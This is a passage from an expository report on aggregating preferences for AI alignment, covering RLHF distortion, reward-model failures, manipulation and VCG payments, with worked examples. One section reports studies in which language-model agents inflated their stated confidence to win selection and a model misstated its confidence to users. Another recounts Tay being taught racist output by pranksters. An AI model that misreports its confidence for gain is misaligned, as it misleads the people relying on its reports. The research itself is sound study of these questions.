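The medium summary has the lowest average utility but narrowly beats each of the others, so it gets the highest reward. The Borda score favors this compromise because the score ignores how much types A and B lose. A concave welfare function can also favor compromises, but it does so by giving extra weight to people who have little.

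The ranking also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. In another of the paper's examples, two types of user disagree about which of two answers is better, and both find a third answer middling. When the third answer's share of the pool rises from 2% to 4%, the top reward switches from one of the disputed answers to the other, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They treated the possible replies as candidate answers and estimated each political group's utilities from how often it gave each reply. Changing the mix of comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top reply for 136 of those.

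### How much welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the best achievable average. In the paper's model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β describes how decisive people are. If a person picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

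They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 2.34 when β is 4.6, and about β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of answers. With β at 4.6, suppose about 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer. Everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group's strong preference for a exactly cancels everyone else's faint preference against it. No method can then identify a from the comparisons, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other answer. If there are many answers, a guess will almost always be wrong.

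The cause is again the shape of σ. A gap of 0.01 raises the probability of a choice by about 0.0115, while a gap of 1, which is 100 times as large, raises it by only 0.49. A unit of utility therefore moves the win rates 2.34 times as much when it is split evenly among 100 people as when one person has all of it.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this lower bound. It trains the model, without fitting a reward, until no rival model could produce answers that people prefer to its own more than half the time. For a fixed list of answers, the result is a *maximal lottery*, a random choice among answers that no other random choice beats on average. If one answer wins a majority against each of the others, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier cycle between targets P, Q and R, it picks each target a third of the time.

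| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far training moves the model | Distortion when the model must stay close to where it started |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | D | D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | Above D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |

With β at 4.6, D² is about 5.5. Nash learning does better because it converts win rates to utilities only once. The trained model wins at least half the time against every rival, including the one with the highest average utility, and converting that win rate into utilities loses at most a factor of D. RLHF compares its top answer with the best answer only indirectly, by how each does against the pool, so the proof applies the factor twice. The resulting D² is only an upper limit on RLHF's distortion, but a separate proof shows that the distortion is at least about β when β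 is large, which is twice the best possible.

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Suppose most comparisons pit a or b against a popular answer c, which the original model almost never produces. The fitted rewards then reflect how a and b fare against c, and hardly at all how they fare against each other. A tiny minority that loves b can make it do slightly better than a against c, even if a has a far higher average utility. Training can't make c common without moving the model too far from the original, so the trained model favors b over a.

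Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF performs when people compare the same kinds of answers that the model gives. The verdict on RLHF may become less harsh, since a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues is subtitled *RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner*.

Nash learning's guarantee is also weakest where intensity matters most. In the example with gaps of 5 and 50, there are only two answers, so Nash learning picks a, just as RLHF does. The average utility is then 3 when it could have been 20, or 6.7 times as much. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these utilities correspond to a β of 50, for which D is 25. The guarantee holds, but it would have allowed a ratio almost four times as large. The guarantee also covers only average utility, and Gölz and colleagues ask whether their approach can be extended to fairness.

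A model can do better if it may give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes a user's groups as input, and achieve a distortion of D for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This method suits a chatbot with user accounts, but not states that share an AI, because they can't each have their own alignment target.

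### People of unknown types

Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of data is enough for a developer to rank answers by average utility if the population consists of several types of people, each with its own utilities, and the data don't record who made which choice.

They also show that, under mild assumptions, a target that ranks answers the same way for all utilities that fit the data must be a weighted sum of the types' utilities. This rules out Nash welfare and maximin. People's choices depend only on the differences in utility between answers, so they don't reveal the zero points that Nash welfare needs or the utility levels that maximin needs. So the plain sum is the only member of the α family that comparisons can identify. A developer who wants any other α has to get each person's zero point from another source.

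Learning the plain sum also requires more information about who chose what. For example, the developer can record when two choices came from the same person. A 50–50 split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps are firmly opposed. Linked choices help distinguish these cases because people with firm preferences choose consistently. The developer can then use this information to partly correct the fit.

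With more information, the developer can target the sum exactly. Suppose a panel with one member of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one person picks a over b are e raised to the gap between that person's utilities for a and b. The odds that a unanimous panel picked a are the product of its members' odds, which is e raised to the sum of their gaps. A reward fitted to these verdicts therefore follows the sum of utilities.

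The drawback is that this discards most of the data. Suppose a panel has three people from the majority in the earlier example and two from the minority. With gaps of 0.1 and 1, all five agree about 7% of the time, and 85% of their unanimous verdicts favor b. With gaps of 5 and 50, a unanimous verdict is almost certain to favor b, but the panel reaches one only about once in 3.3 million tries.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, methods that train the model directly on panel verdicts, without fitting a reward for each type, cannot avoid this waste. They suggest fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards. This uses all the data but requires the developer to know everyone's type.

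They also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with three simulated types of people: one preferred long texts, one short and one medium-length. The fitted reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, a modest gain over the 89.6% from ordinary training.

### Ranking an answer below one that everyone likes less

So far, every answer has had its own reward, but a real reward model computes rewards from an answer's features so that it can also score answers that nobody has compared. In 2024 Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can give an answer a lower reward than another answer even when everyone prefers the first. An AI trained on that reward could fail to be Pareto efficient, although maximizing any sum of utilities with positive weights guarantees Pareto efficiency.

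*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens with one person and three answers. Suppose the person values the first feature at 0.5 per unit and the second at 1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Person's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

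The fit's two weights can point in any direction, but their overall size is fixed. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature. The fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature and ranks c below b, although the person prefers c.

With only one person, the limit on the weights makes the fit go wrong. With several people, disagreement has a similar effect, because a large gap in reward between two disputed answers fits somebody's choices very badly. The total weight is then limited, and it goes to the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features, so a small difference on which everyone agrees can get too little weight.

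Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

The proposed repair changes the data instead of the model. If comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, and every pair of answers differs by the same amount, then a reward that is linear in the features respects unanimity. A developer can equalize the size of the differences by rescaling each comparison in the loss, and even out the directions by reweighting comparisons or collecting more. Doing only one isn't enough, since unanimity can still fail when the directions are even but the sizes differ.

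The proof covers only linear rewards and an idealized, continuous spread of comparisons. It also doesn't guarantee that the reward follows majorities, even when the majorities are consistent with one another. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the reward should follow them, because if there were two camps, one that grew from 49% to 51% would then win every comparison on which they disagree.

### Cycles and near-duplicates

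A majority cycle causes a different problem, because no reward can fit it however the developer weights the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two thirds requires a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it began. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

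A reward model that represents two of the answers identically avoids the cycle but mispredicts choices between those two. Dong and colleagues prove that any reward model's error splits into two parts, one from distinctions the model misses and one from choices that no reward can fit. Representing answers in more detail reduces the first part and tends to increase the second. In tests on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

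That error measures how well the reward predicts choices, not how well off people are. The three states' preferences over P, Q and R form a cycle, yet Q has the highest total utility, 18. If each state always picks the target it prefers, all three targets get the same reward, and the maximal lottery produces an average total of only 14.3. So when choices always follow preferences and those preferences form a cycle, comparisons can fail to reveal an option that is clearly the best by summed welfare.

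Near-duplicate answers are a more common problem. Each paraphrase adds to an answer's share of the pool, and a rise from 2% to 4% was enough to change the top answer in the example from Shirali and colleagues. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that standard reward fitting has this weakness, and proposed a reweighted loss that removes it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, each candidate answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so ten paraphrases of one answer together count about as much as a single copy. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. This method requires a measure of distance between answers, so somebody still has to decide when two answers count as the same.

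Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves that a modified lottery is also unaffected by copies that are slightly worse than the original. The paper uses this lottery to compare AI models, not to train them. In that setting, the worse copies might be older versions of a model.

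### Asking each person for more

Halpern and colleagues treat the process as a series of design choices, from the question people answer to the model's final behavior, and much of the recent work they survey changes the question. In models where a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how common each type of person is. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also reveal much more than asking them to compare two. The time someone takes to choose may also help, because it can indicate how strongly they feel.

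Halpern and colleagues conclude that once a developer knows the types, an AI could maximize any welfare function. But the developer still needs a zero point for utility. When utility is a weighted sum of features with no constant added, an answer whose features are all zero has zero utility by assumption. If zero stands for how well a state would do without the agreement, the developer would probably have to ask the state how well that is.

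## Do stakeholders gain by misreporting what they want?

An AI that asks stakeholders how well off they would be gives them a chance to lie. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns stakeholders' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. It is *strategyproof* if, whatever the others report, no stakeholder can get more true utility by lying than by reporting honestly. Splitting every good equally is strategyproof because the reports don't affect the split. Maximizing summed concave welfare generally isn't, because what a stakeholder gets depends on what it reports.

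### Claiming to benefit more, or less

The example of A and B dividing a unit of computing power shows how much a stakeholder can gain by lying. A's utility is 4 times its share, and B's utility equals its share. The AI gives each a share proportional to v^((1−α)/α), where v is that stakeholder's utility per unit of computing power. The AI can't observe v, so it has to use the values A and B report.

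If α is 1/2, the shares are proportional to the reports. B gets 0.2 if it honestly reports 1, but 16/20, or 0.8, if it reports 16. If α is 2, the AI gives more to the party that benefits less, so a party gains by understating its benefit. A can raise its share from one third to two thirds by reporting 1/4 instead of 4.

| α | Reports | A's true utility | B's true utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
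| 1/2 | Both honest | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1/2 | B reports 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Both honest | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A reports 1/4 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Any | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A's lie at α = 2 raises the total, because more computing power goes to the party that uses it better. But it halves B's utility, and a designer would presumably choose α = 2 to protect parties like B.

A would probably respond to B's lie with a bigger one. If any number were allowed, both would keep exaggerating further, so the designer would have to set limits, say 1/100 and 100. Each party then does best by reporting 100 if α is between 0 and 1, and 1/100 if α is above 1, whatever the other reports. Since both report the same number in either case, the AI splits the computing power equally, and the designer's choice of α no longer affects the outcome.

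If α is exactly 1, v drops out of the formula and neither party gains by inflating or deflating it. This is a good argument for logarithms, but it applies only to lies about scale. A party can still lie about its zero point, such as the welfare it would have without the AI. Suppose B falsely claims that it would have a utility of 0.4 without the AI. The AI then maximizes A's utility times the amount by which B's utility exceeds 0.4, and B's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

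### Claiming to want the other good

Even if the parties report their zeros honestly, one of them can manipulate Nash welfare when there is more than one good. Suppose A and B divide a unit of computing power and a unit of data storage. A truly values the computing power at 0.8 and the storage at 0.2, while B truly values each at 0.5.

According to *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a division maximizes Nash welfare exactly when every piece of a good goes to a party whose utility it raises by the largest percentage. With honest reports, the AI therefore gives A all the computing power and B all the storage, for utilities of 0.8 and 0.5. A little more computing power would raise A's utility and B's by the same percentage, so the AI has no reason to move any.

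Now suppose B reports values of 0.75 for the computing power and 0.25 for the storage. The AI calculates that B gets only 0.25 from the storage, and that extra computing power would raise B's utility three times as fast as A's in percentage terms. It therefore moves computing power to B until moving more would raise B's utility by the same percentage as it lowers A's, which happens when B has a third of the computing power. B's true utility is now 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67, while A's has fallen to 0.53. B gained by understating how much it valued the storage, which it was going to get anyway.

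Bei and colleagues explain that when goods are divisible and each party's utility is the sum of its values for what it receives, a party can at most double its utility by misreporting. B could have got slightly more than 0.67, but less than 0.69. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) proves that when everyone misreports, each choosing its best reply to the others, Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the true utilities) is still at least half of what honest reports would produce. These results are reassuring about the AI's overall performance, but a party that can raise its utility by a third still has a strong motive to lie.

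### Teaching a robot that serves several people

An AI that learns by watching people has the same problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what each wants, and then maximizes the sum of their payoffs. A robot's only teacher wants it to learn their preferences accurately, but when there are several teachers, each would prefer it to maximize their own payoff instead of the sum, so each may have a reason to mislead it. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that every learning method can give people a reason to mislead the robot, apart from a few unattractive ones such as letting one person decide.

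Fickinger and colleagues prove that a good lie isn't too hard to compute when a robot learns by a common method, which pools the demonstrations and fits a single reward to them. A robot trained this way does each thing about as often, on average, as its teachers did. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between cleaning and cooking. Teacher A demonstrates eight hours of cleaning, and teacher B wants five. If B honestly demonstrates five, the robot cleans for six and a half. If B demonstrates only two, it cleans for five. In general, a strategic teacher multiplies what they want by the number of teachers, subtracts what everyone else demonstrated, and comes as close to the result as the environment allows. This is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

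In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested such a solver on a 5 by 6 grid, where each teacher cared about some of three features of the squares. The strategic teacher put a weight of 0.9 on the first feature, 1 on the second and 0 on the third. When the other teacher cared only about the first feature, the strategic teacher did best with an honest demonstration. When the other teacher cared only about the third, a misleading demonstration worked better. In these examples, lying helped only when the teachers' interests conflicted, which is also when an AI most needs accurate information about what each person wants.

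Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages. The pranksters lost nothing by doing so. The proposed remedy is therefore to learn from actions that have real consequences for the person who takes them. Each person then maximizes

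β × (payoff from their own demonstration) + (expected payoff from what the robot does later)

where β is the weight they put on the demonstration's own consequences. Misleading the robot now means doing something one doesn't want to do, and if β is large enough, the cost always exceeds the gain.

Suppose three voters choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one has voted for that voter's second choice and one for the third. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average. A vote for the second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the voter gains by lying. Now suppose the voter also gets an option's utility just from voting for it, with β = 1. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so the voter does better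 by voting honestly.

When votes have no direct consequences and each voter's utilities add up to 1, a voter could gain from such a lie with one third of all possible utilities. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fraction falls to one ninth when β is 1. The same calculation gives 1/(3 + 6β) for any β, so the fraction shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal which action has the highest total value, because they show only what each person likes best. If two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the second action has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose actions repeatedly, with the robot carrying out a choice only the first time that person makes it. Impatient people will choose their favorite action first, then their second favorite, and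 so reveal their whole ranking. The robot then chooses an action at random, favoring those with high ranks. This method's distortion grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

This is early theory, tested only on toy problems, and Fickinger and colleagues describe the general problem as open. The remedy also works worst when the AI's later behavior matters most. In their grid, the strategic teacher had reason to be honest once β was above 100, which means caring a hundred times as much about the demonstration as about the robot's later behavior. A state that helps to train a shared AI has the opposite priorities, because the training session hardly matters to it and the AI might act for years.

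### AI agents that report for someone

Stakeholders may leave the reporting to AI agents, and these agents misreport when they stand to gain. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents 200 web-search tasks. Each agent proposed a source and stated its confidence that the source was relevant, and a coordinator used the two most confident agents. When the researchers told the agents they would be rewarded for being selected, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% raised it enough to cross the cutoff for selection.

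The researchers then added an accuracy score under which honesty is optimal when nothing else is at stake. The average inflation fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. This happened because the penalty grows with the square of the lie, so a small lie near the cutoff is always worthwhile. An agent that overstates its confidence by 0.05 loses only 0.0025 times the weight of the score, while crossing the cutoff earns the whole reward.

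Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies. *Compensated scoring* subtracts the value of being selected from the agent's payoff, so that only the accuracy score remains. *Audited pivot scoring* does the same, and also rewards agents for results that random checks confirm and penalizes them for displacing others. In these tests, the agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report.

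| Payoff rule | Agents crossing the cutoff | Average gap between report and belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score alone | 75.3% | 0.325 |
| Compensated scoring | 2.1% | 0.007 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% | 0.014 |

Under the accuracy score alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6% without it. Helping agents calculate their payoffs apparently made them less honest under this rule, which doesn't reward honesty, but more honest under rules that do.

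Both remedies require the platform to know how much being selected is worth to each agent. In simulations where the platform misjudged this value by 5%, audited pivot scoring selected correctly, meaning as it would have with honest reports, only 46.5% of the time, and compensated scoring did so about 15% of the time. A platform that hands out the reward itself can get this value right, but the designer of an AI shared by several states would have to know how much each state gains from the AI's decisions, which is the information the designer was asking the states to report.

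Agents can misreport even when they know the truth precisely. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language model its exact chance of being right on each task. The model then chose what to signal to a user deciding whether to delegate the task. It misstated its confidence in every situation tested, mostly in one direction.

Agents are much more honest when the rules reward honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested agents that applied for schools, nursery places or jobs by submitting a ranking. One of the rules tested, *deferred acceptance*, is strategyproof for applicants because schools hold applications only provisionally, so listing a popular school first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the others. Under the *Boston rule*, schools permanently fill their places with applicants who ranked them first. An applicant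 rejected by a popular first choice may then find their second choice full, so they can sometimes do better by ranking a safer school first.

In the settings comparable to an earlier experiment with people, the agents reported their true rankings about 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, while people did so about 55% of the time. Under the Boston rule, the agents often misreported their rankings, and those that did tended to get better places. The agents sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither, so they may have been recalling textbook results.

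The AI agents' honesty also varied with the model and the scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically honest only 70 to 90% of the time under another strategyproof rule, and agents misreported somewhat more often when applying for jobs than for schools. But the main pattern is clear enough to raise a concern about summed concave welfare, which rewards lies as the Boston rule does. Stakeholders who report through AI agents may exploit it more consistently than they would by reporting themselves.

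### People who know they are training an AI

People also change their behavior when they know an AI is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the experiment. The researchers told some participants that the player's algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group used the two buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests they were trying to influence what they would get. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they change their behavior in this way on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it.

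Such behavior misleads a platform that takes it at face value. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) points out that data collected under one algorithm is then a poor guide to how people would behave under another. An AI developer who changes the welfare function may have the same problem, because people chose their earlier reports in response to the previous function.

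People sometimes distort their answers for unselfish reasons. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The study had five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, and the sums were between $1 and $6. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers changed those answers to teach it to be fair, even when they couldn't benefit from the training themselves. They kept up the new behavior in a later session, after the researchers had told them their answers would no longer train anything.

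In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had participants train an AI to respond to offers. Participants tended to reject unfair offers, even though they could have earned more by accepting them, both immediately and later. An AI that infers people's ordinary behavior from these responses will overestimate how much they are willing to pay for fairness.

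None of these experiments had people compete over what a single AI would do for all of them. The music listeners mostly wanted the algorithm to serve them better, which would take nothing from anyone else, and the ultimatum players gave up money for a principle. The experiments show that people respond to what they think an AI is learning, but they didn't measure how often people would exaggerate to take something from one another.

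### Whether stakeholders know enough to lie

Bei and colleagues defend Nash welfare on the grounds that a profitable lie is hard to work out and requires information about the other parties that is hard to get. The example with two goods partly supports them. B gained by reporting 0.75 and 0.25 because A's true values were 0.8 and 0.2. If A's values had been 0.7 and 0.3, the AI would have concluded that B cared more than A about computing power relative to storage. It would have given A all the storage and B about 71% of the computing power. B's true utility would then have been 0.36 instead of the 0.5 it gets by being honest, and A's would have been 0.5 instead of 0.7. Since both would have been worse off than if B had been honest, the allocation would have been inefficient, although it would have been efficient if B's report had been true.

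Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure this defense by how many other parties' reports someone must know before some lie is both safe and potentially profitable. They call a lie *safe* if it can never leave the liar worse off than honesty would. In an auction where the winner pays a weighted average of the two highest bids, a bidder has to know every other bid to find such a lie, so a cautious bidder will probably be honest.

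By this measure, the split of computing power does as badly as possible unless α is 1. When α is 1/2, B's share rises with its report whatever A reports, so B can safely exaggerate without knowing anything about A.

Nash welfare can also reward a stakeholder who lies without knowing what the other will report, if the goods can't be divided. Suppose A and B both want a data center and a patent, and A values the data center at 9 and the patent at 1. If A is honest and B claims to want only the data center, the AI gives B the data center and A the patent, because any other allocation makes the product of their reported utilities zero. But if A also claims to want only the data center, the product is zero whatever the AI does, so it has to break a tie. If ties go to A, A gets the data center whatever B reports. Even a coin toss would give A an expected utility of 4.5, compared with 1 for being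 honest.

Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, call a rule *obviously manipulable* if some lie improves a party's best case or its worst case. They prove that, with indivisible goods, maximizing either Nash welfare or the lowest utility is obviously manipulable for any number of parties. If the AI first rescales each party's values to add up to 1, there is a way to maximize the sum of utilities that isn't obviously manipulable, but only with three or more parties.

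The defense is also weaker for states and large firms than for strangers on a website, because they study one another closely and have the resources to compute the best lie. Hoshino and colleagues gave their agents complete information about everyone's preferences, but under a more complicated rule the agents were still bad at lying and often ended up with worse places. However, the agents were GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and today's models are far better at such calculations.

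A designer could search for a stakeholder's best lie to estimate in advance how much the stakeholder might gain from it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this approach for mechanisms that a neural network learns from data. Developers penalize the network for its *regret*, the most that a party could gain by misreporting. But if the search misses the best lie, it underestimates the regret, and a mechanism that seemed to discourage lying in training can still reward a stakeholder who searches harder.

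## Can payments make honest reporting worthwhile?

If an AI maximizes the plain sum of utilities, the right payments make honest reporting each stakeholder's best choice, whatever the others report. If the AI applies a concave function to the utilities, generally no payments can make every lie unprofitable. Even with a plain sum, the payments use up money, and the result depends on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

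### Charging each party for the loss it causes

The standard method is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each party reports how much money each outcome is worth to it. The AI picks the outcome with the highest total, then charges each party the loss its participation causes the others.

Suppose A, B and C must choose between outcomes P, Q and R, which they value as follows in millions of dollars:

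| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Total without A | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Total without B | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| Total without C | 10 | 12 | 9 |

The AI picks Q, which has the highest total, 17. Without A, the AI would have picked R, which is worth 13 to B and C together. They get only 11 from Q, so A pays 2. B also pays 2, because without B the AI would have picked P, worth 13 to A and C. C pays nothing, because the AI would have picked Q anyway.

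A would rather have P, and can get it by claiming that P is worth 20. But P is worth 3 to B and C together, and R would have been worth 13 to them, so A has to pay the difference of 10. That leaves A with nothing, whereas honest reporting would have left it with 4.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof that honesty is always best. A's payoff after the charge is

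(A's true value for the chosen outcome) + (the others' reported value for it) − (the most the others could have had without A)

A's report can't affect the last term. If A is honest, the AI maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so it picks the outcome that leaves A best off after paying. This holds even if the others are dishonest, so A doesn't need to guess what they will say.

### Why this fails with a concave sum

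The proof works because A and the AI have the same objective. Suppose the AI instead maximizes the sum of the square roots of the parties' values, and charges each party for the loss it causes in the sum of the others' square roots. A now wants the AI to maximize A's value plus the others' square roots, but the AI counts the square root of A's reported value. A can get the outcome it prefers by reporting the squares of its true values.

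The earlier plans X, Y and Z are worth (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4) to A and B. If both are honest, the AI picks Y, and A pays 0.27 and keeps 6.73. If A instead reports the squares of its values, 100, 49 and 16, the AI picks X, and A pays 1 and keeps 9. Squaring is also B's best policy, whatever A reports. When both square their values, the AI's square roots cancel the squares, so it maximizes the plain sum.

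Changing the payments wouldn't help. Suppose the AI maximizes the product of utilities, A's values are still 10, 7 and 4, and B could have either of two sets of values:

| | X | Y | Z | Plan with the highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's values, first case | 1 | 3 | 4 | Y |
| B's values, second case | 11 | 13.1 | 14 | X |

B's charge for a given plan can't depend on B's own report, or B would choose whichever report got it that plan most cheaply. The charges are therefore the same in both cases. In the first case, B gains 2 from having Y instead of X, so B will be honest only if Y costs at most 2 more than X. In the second case, B gains 2.1, so B will be honest only if Y costs at least 2.1 more. No charges satisfy both conditions. The square-root rule makes the same two choices, so it fails as well.

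The product rule gives B's preferences less weight in the second case because B does well under every plan. Concave functions are meant to do this, but payments can depend only on how much better one plan is for B than another.

The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that the problem is general. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, the parties may value them in any way, and each outcome wins for some set of reports. Payments can then make honesty always best only if the AI picks the outcome x that maximizes

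Σ λᵢ vᵢ(x) − κ(x)

where vᵢ(x) is party i's value for x, λᵢ is a fixed weight, and κ(x) is a fixed constant for each outcome. A designer may give a poor state a larger weight in advance, but the weight can't shrink as the state reports doing better.

Roberts' theorem allows negative values, which have no logarithm, so it doesn't strictly apply to a sum of logarithms. In *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, Debasis Mishra and Arunava Sen (2010) extend the result to cases where each party's values can lie anywhere in a limited range, say between 0 and 100. They show that payments can still make honest reporting worthwhile only if the rule maximizes a weighted sum of values, provided that the rule doesn't favor any outcome by name. Summed concave welfare meets that condition. Rules that don't meet it can be exceptions, and Mishra and Sen describe one with two parties and values between 0 and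 1.

### When each party reports a single number

Payments can enforce more rules when each party has only one number to report. In the example where A and B divide a unit of computing power, that number is v, a party's utility per unit. Suitable payments can make honesty best for a party if and only if its share never falls when its reported v rises. This condition goes back to work by Roger Myerson in 1981.

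When α is 2, for example, A can raise its share from one third to two thirds by reporting 1/4 instead of 4. To deter this lie, the AI would have to charge more for the larger share. But the extra third is worth 1.33 to a party whose v is 4, and only 0.08 to one whose v is 1/4. Any charge high enough to stop a party with a v of 4 from reporting 1/4 would lead a party with a v of 1/4 to report 4.

The shares are proportional to v^((1−α)/α), so they fall as v rises only when α is above 1. Payments can therefore make honest reporting worthwhile when α is at most 1, but not when it is higher. An AI that relies on them can favor the party that benefits more from computing power, but not the one that benefits less.

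For α = 1/2, honest reporting is worthwhile if each party pays for each small part of its share at a rate equal to the lowest v it could have reported and still received that part. If both report honestly, A pays 0.81 and B pays 0.09. If B reports 16 instead of 1, it pays 3.24 for computing power that is worth only 0.8 to it.

The payments also raise the ratio of A's utility to B's from 16 (3.2 against 0.2) to about 22 (2.39 against 0.11). The AI maximizes welfare with α = 1/2 only if we measure welfare before payments, although the parties presumably care about what they have left afterwards.

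### What a dollar is worth

VCG assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a party however much it has already paid. Suppose a party has $100 million, and its utility from money is the square root of the amount in millions. It would pay up to $36 million for an outcome that adds 2 units of utility, since paying that much lowers its utility from money from 10 to 8. If it had already paid $36 million, it would pay only up to $28 million more for the same gain.

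Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, prove that small departures from this assumption can prevent payments from making honesty always best. Their theorem covers mechanisms that don't randomize, never pay money out, never leave a party worse off than it would be with its worst outcome and no charge, and can select any of at least three outcomes. Suppose parties may have any of the preferences that VCG allows, plus even one type whose willingness to pay extra for a better outcome depends on what the party is already being charged. Then honesty is always best only if the mechanism lets a single party choose among outcomes at fixed prices. Budget limits and diminishing returns from money can both create such preferences. The case for summed concave welfare starts from diminishing returns, so its supporters can't easily assume them away for payments.

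VCG also gives the rich more say, because it measures how much a party wants something by what the party would pay. A party with $400 million and the same utility function for money would pay $76 million for the same 2 units of utility, so the AI would count the richer party's gain as more than twice the poorer party's. The designer could give the poorer party a larger weight, but would have to base that weight on something other than the party's own report.

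### Where the money goes

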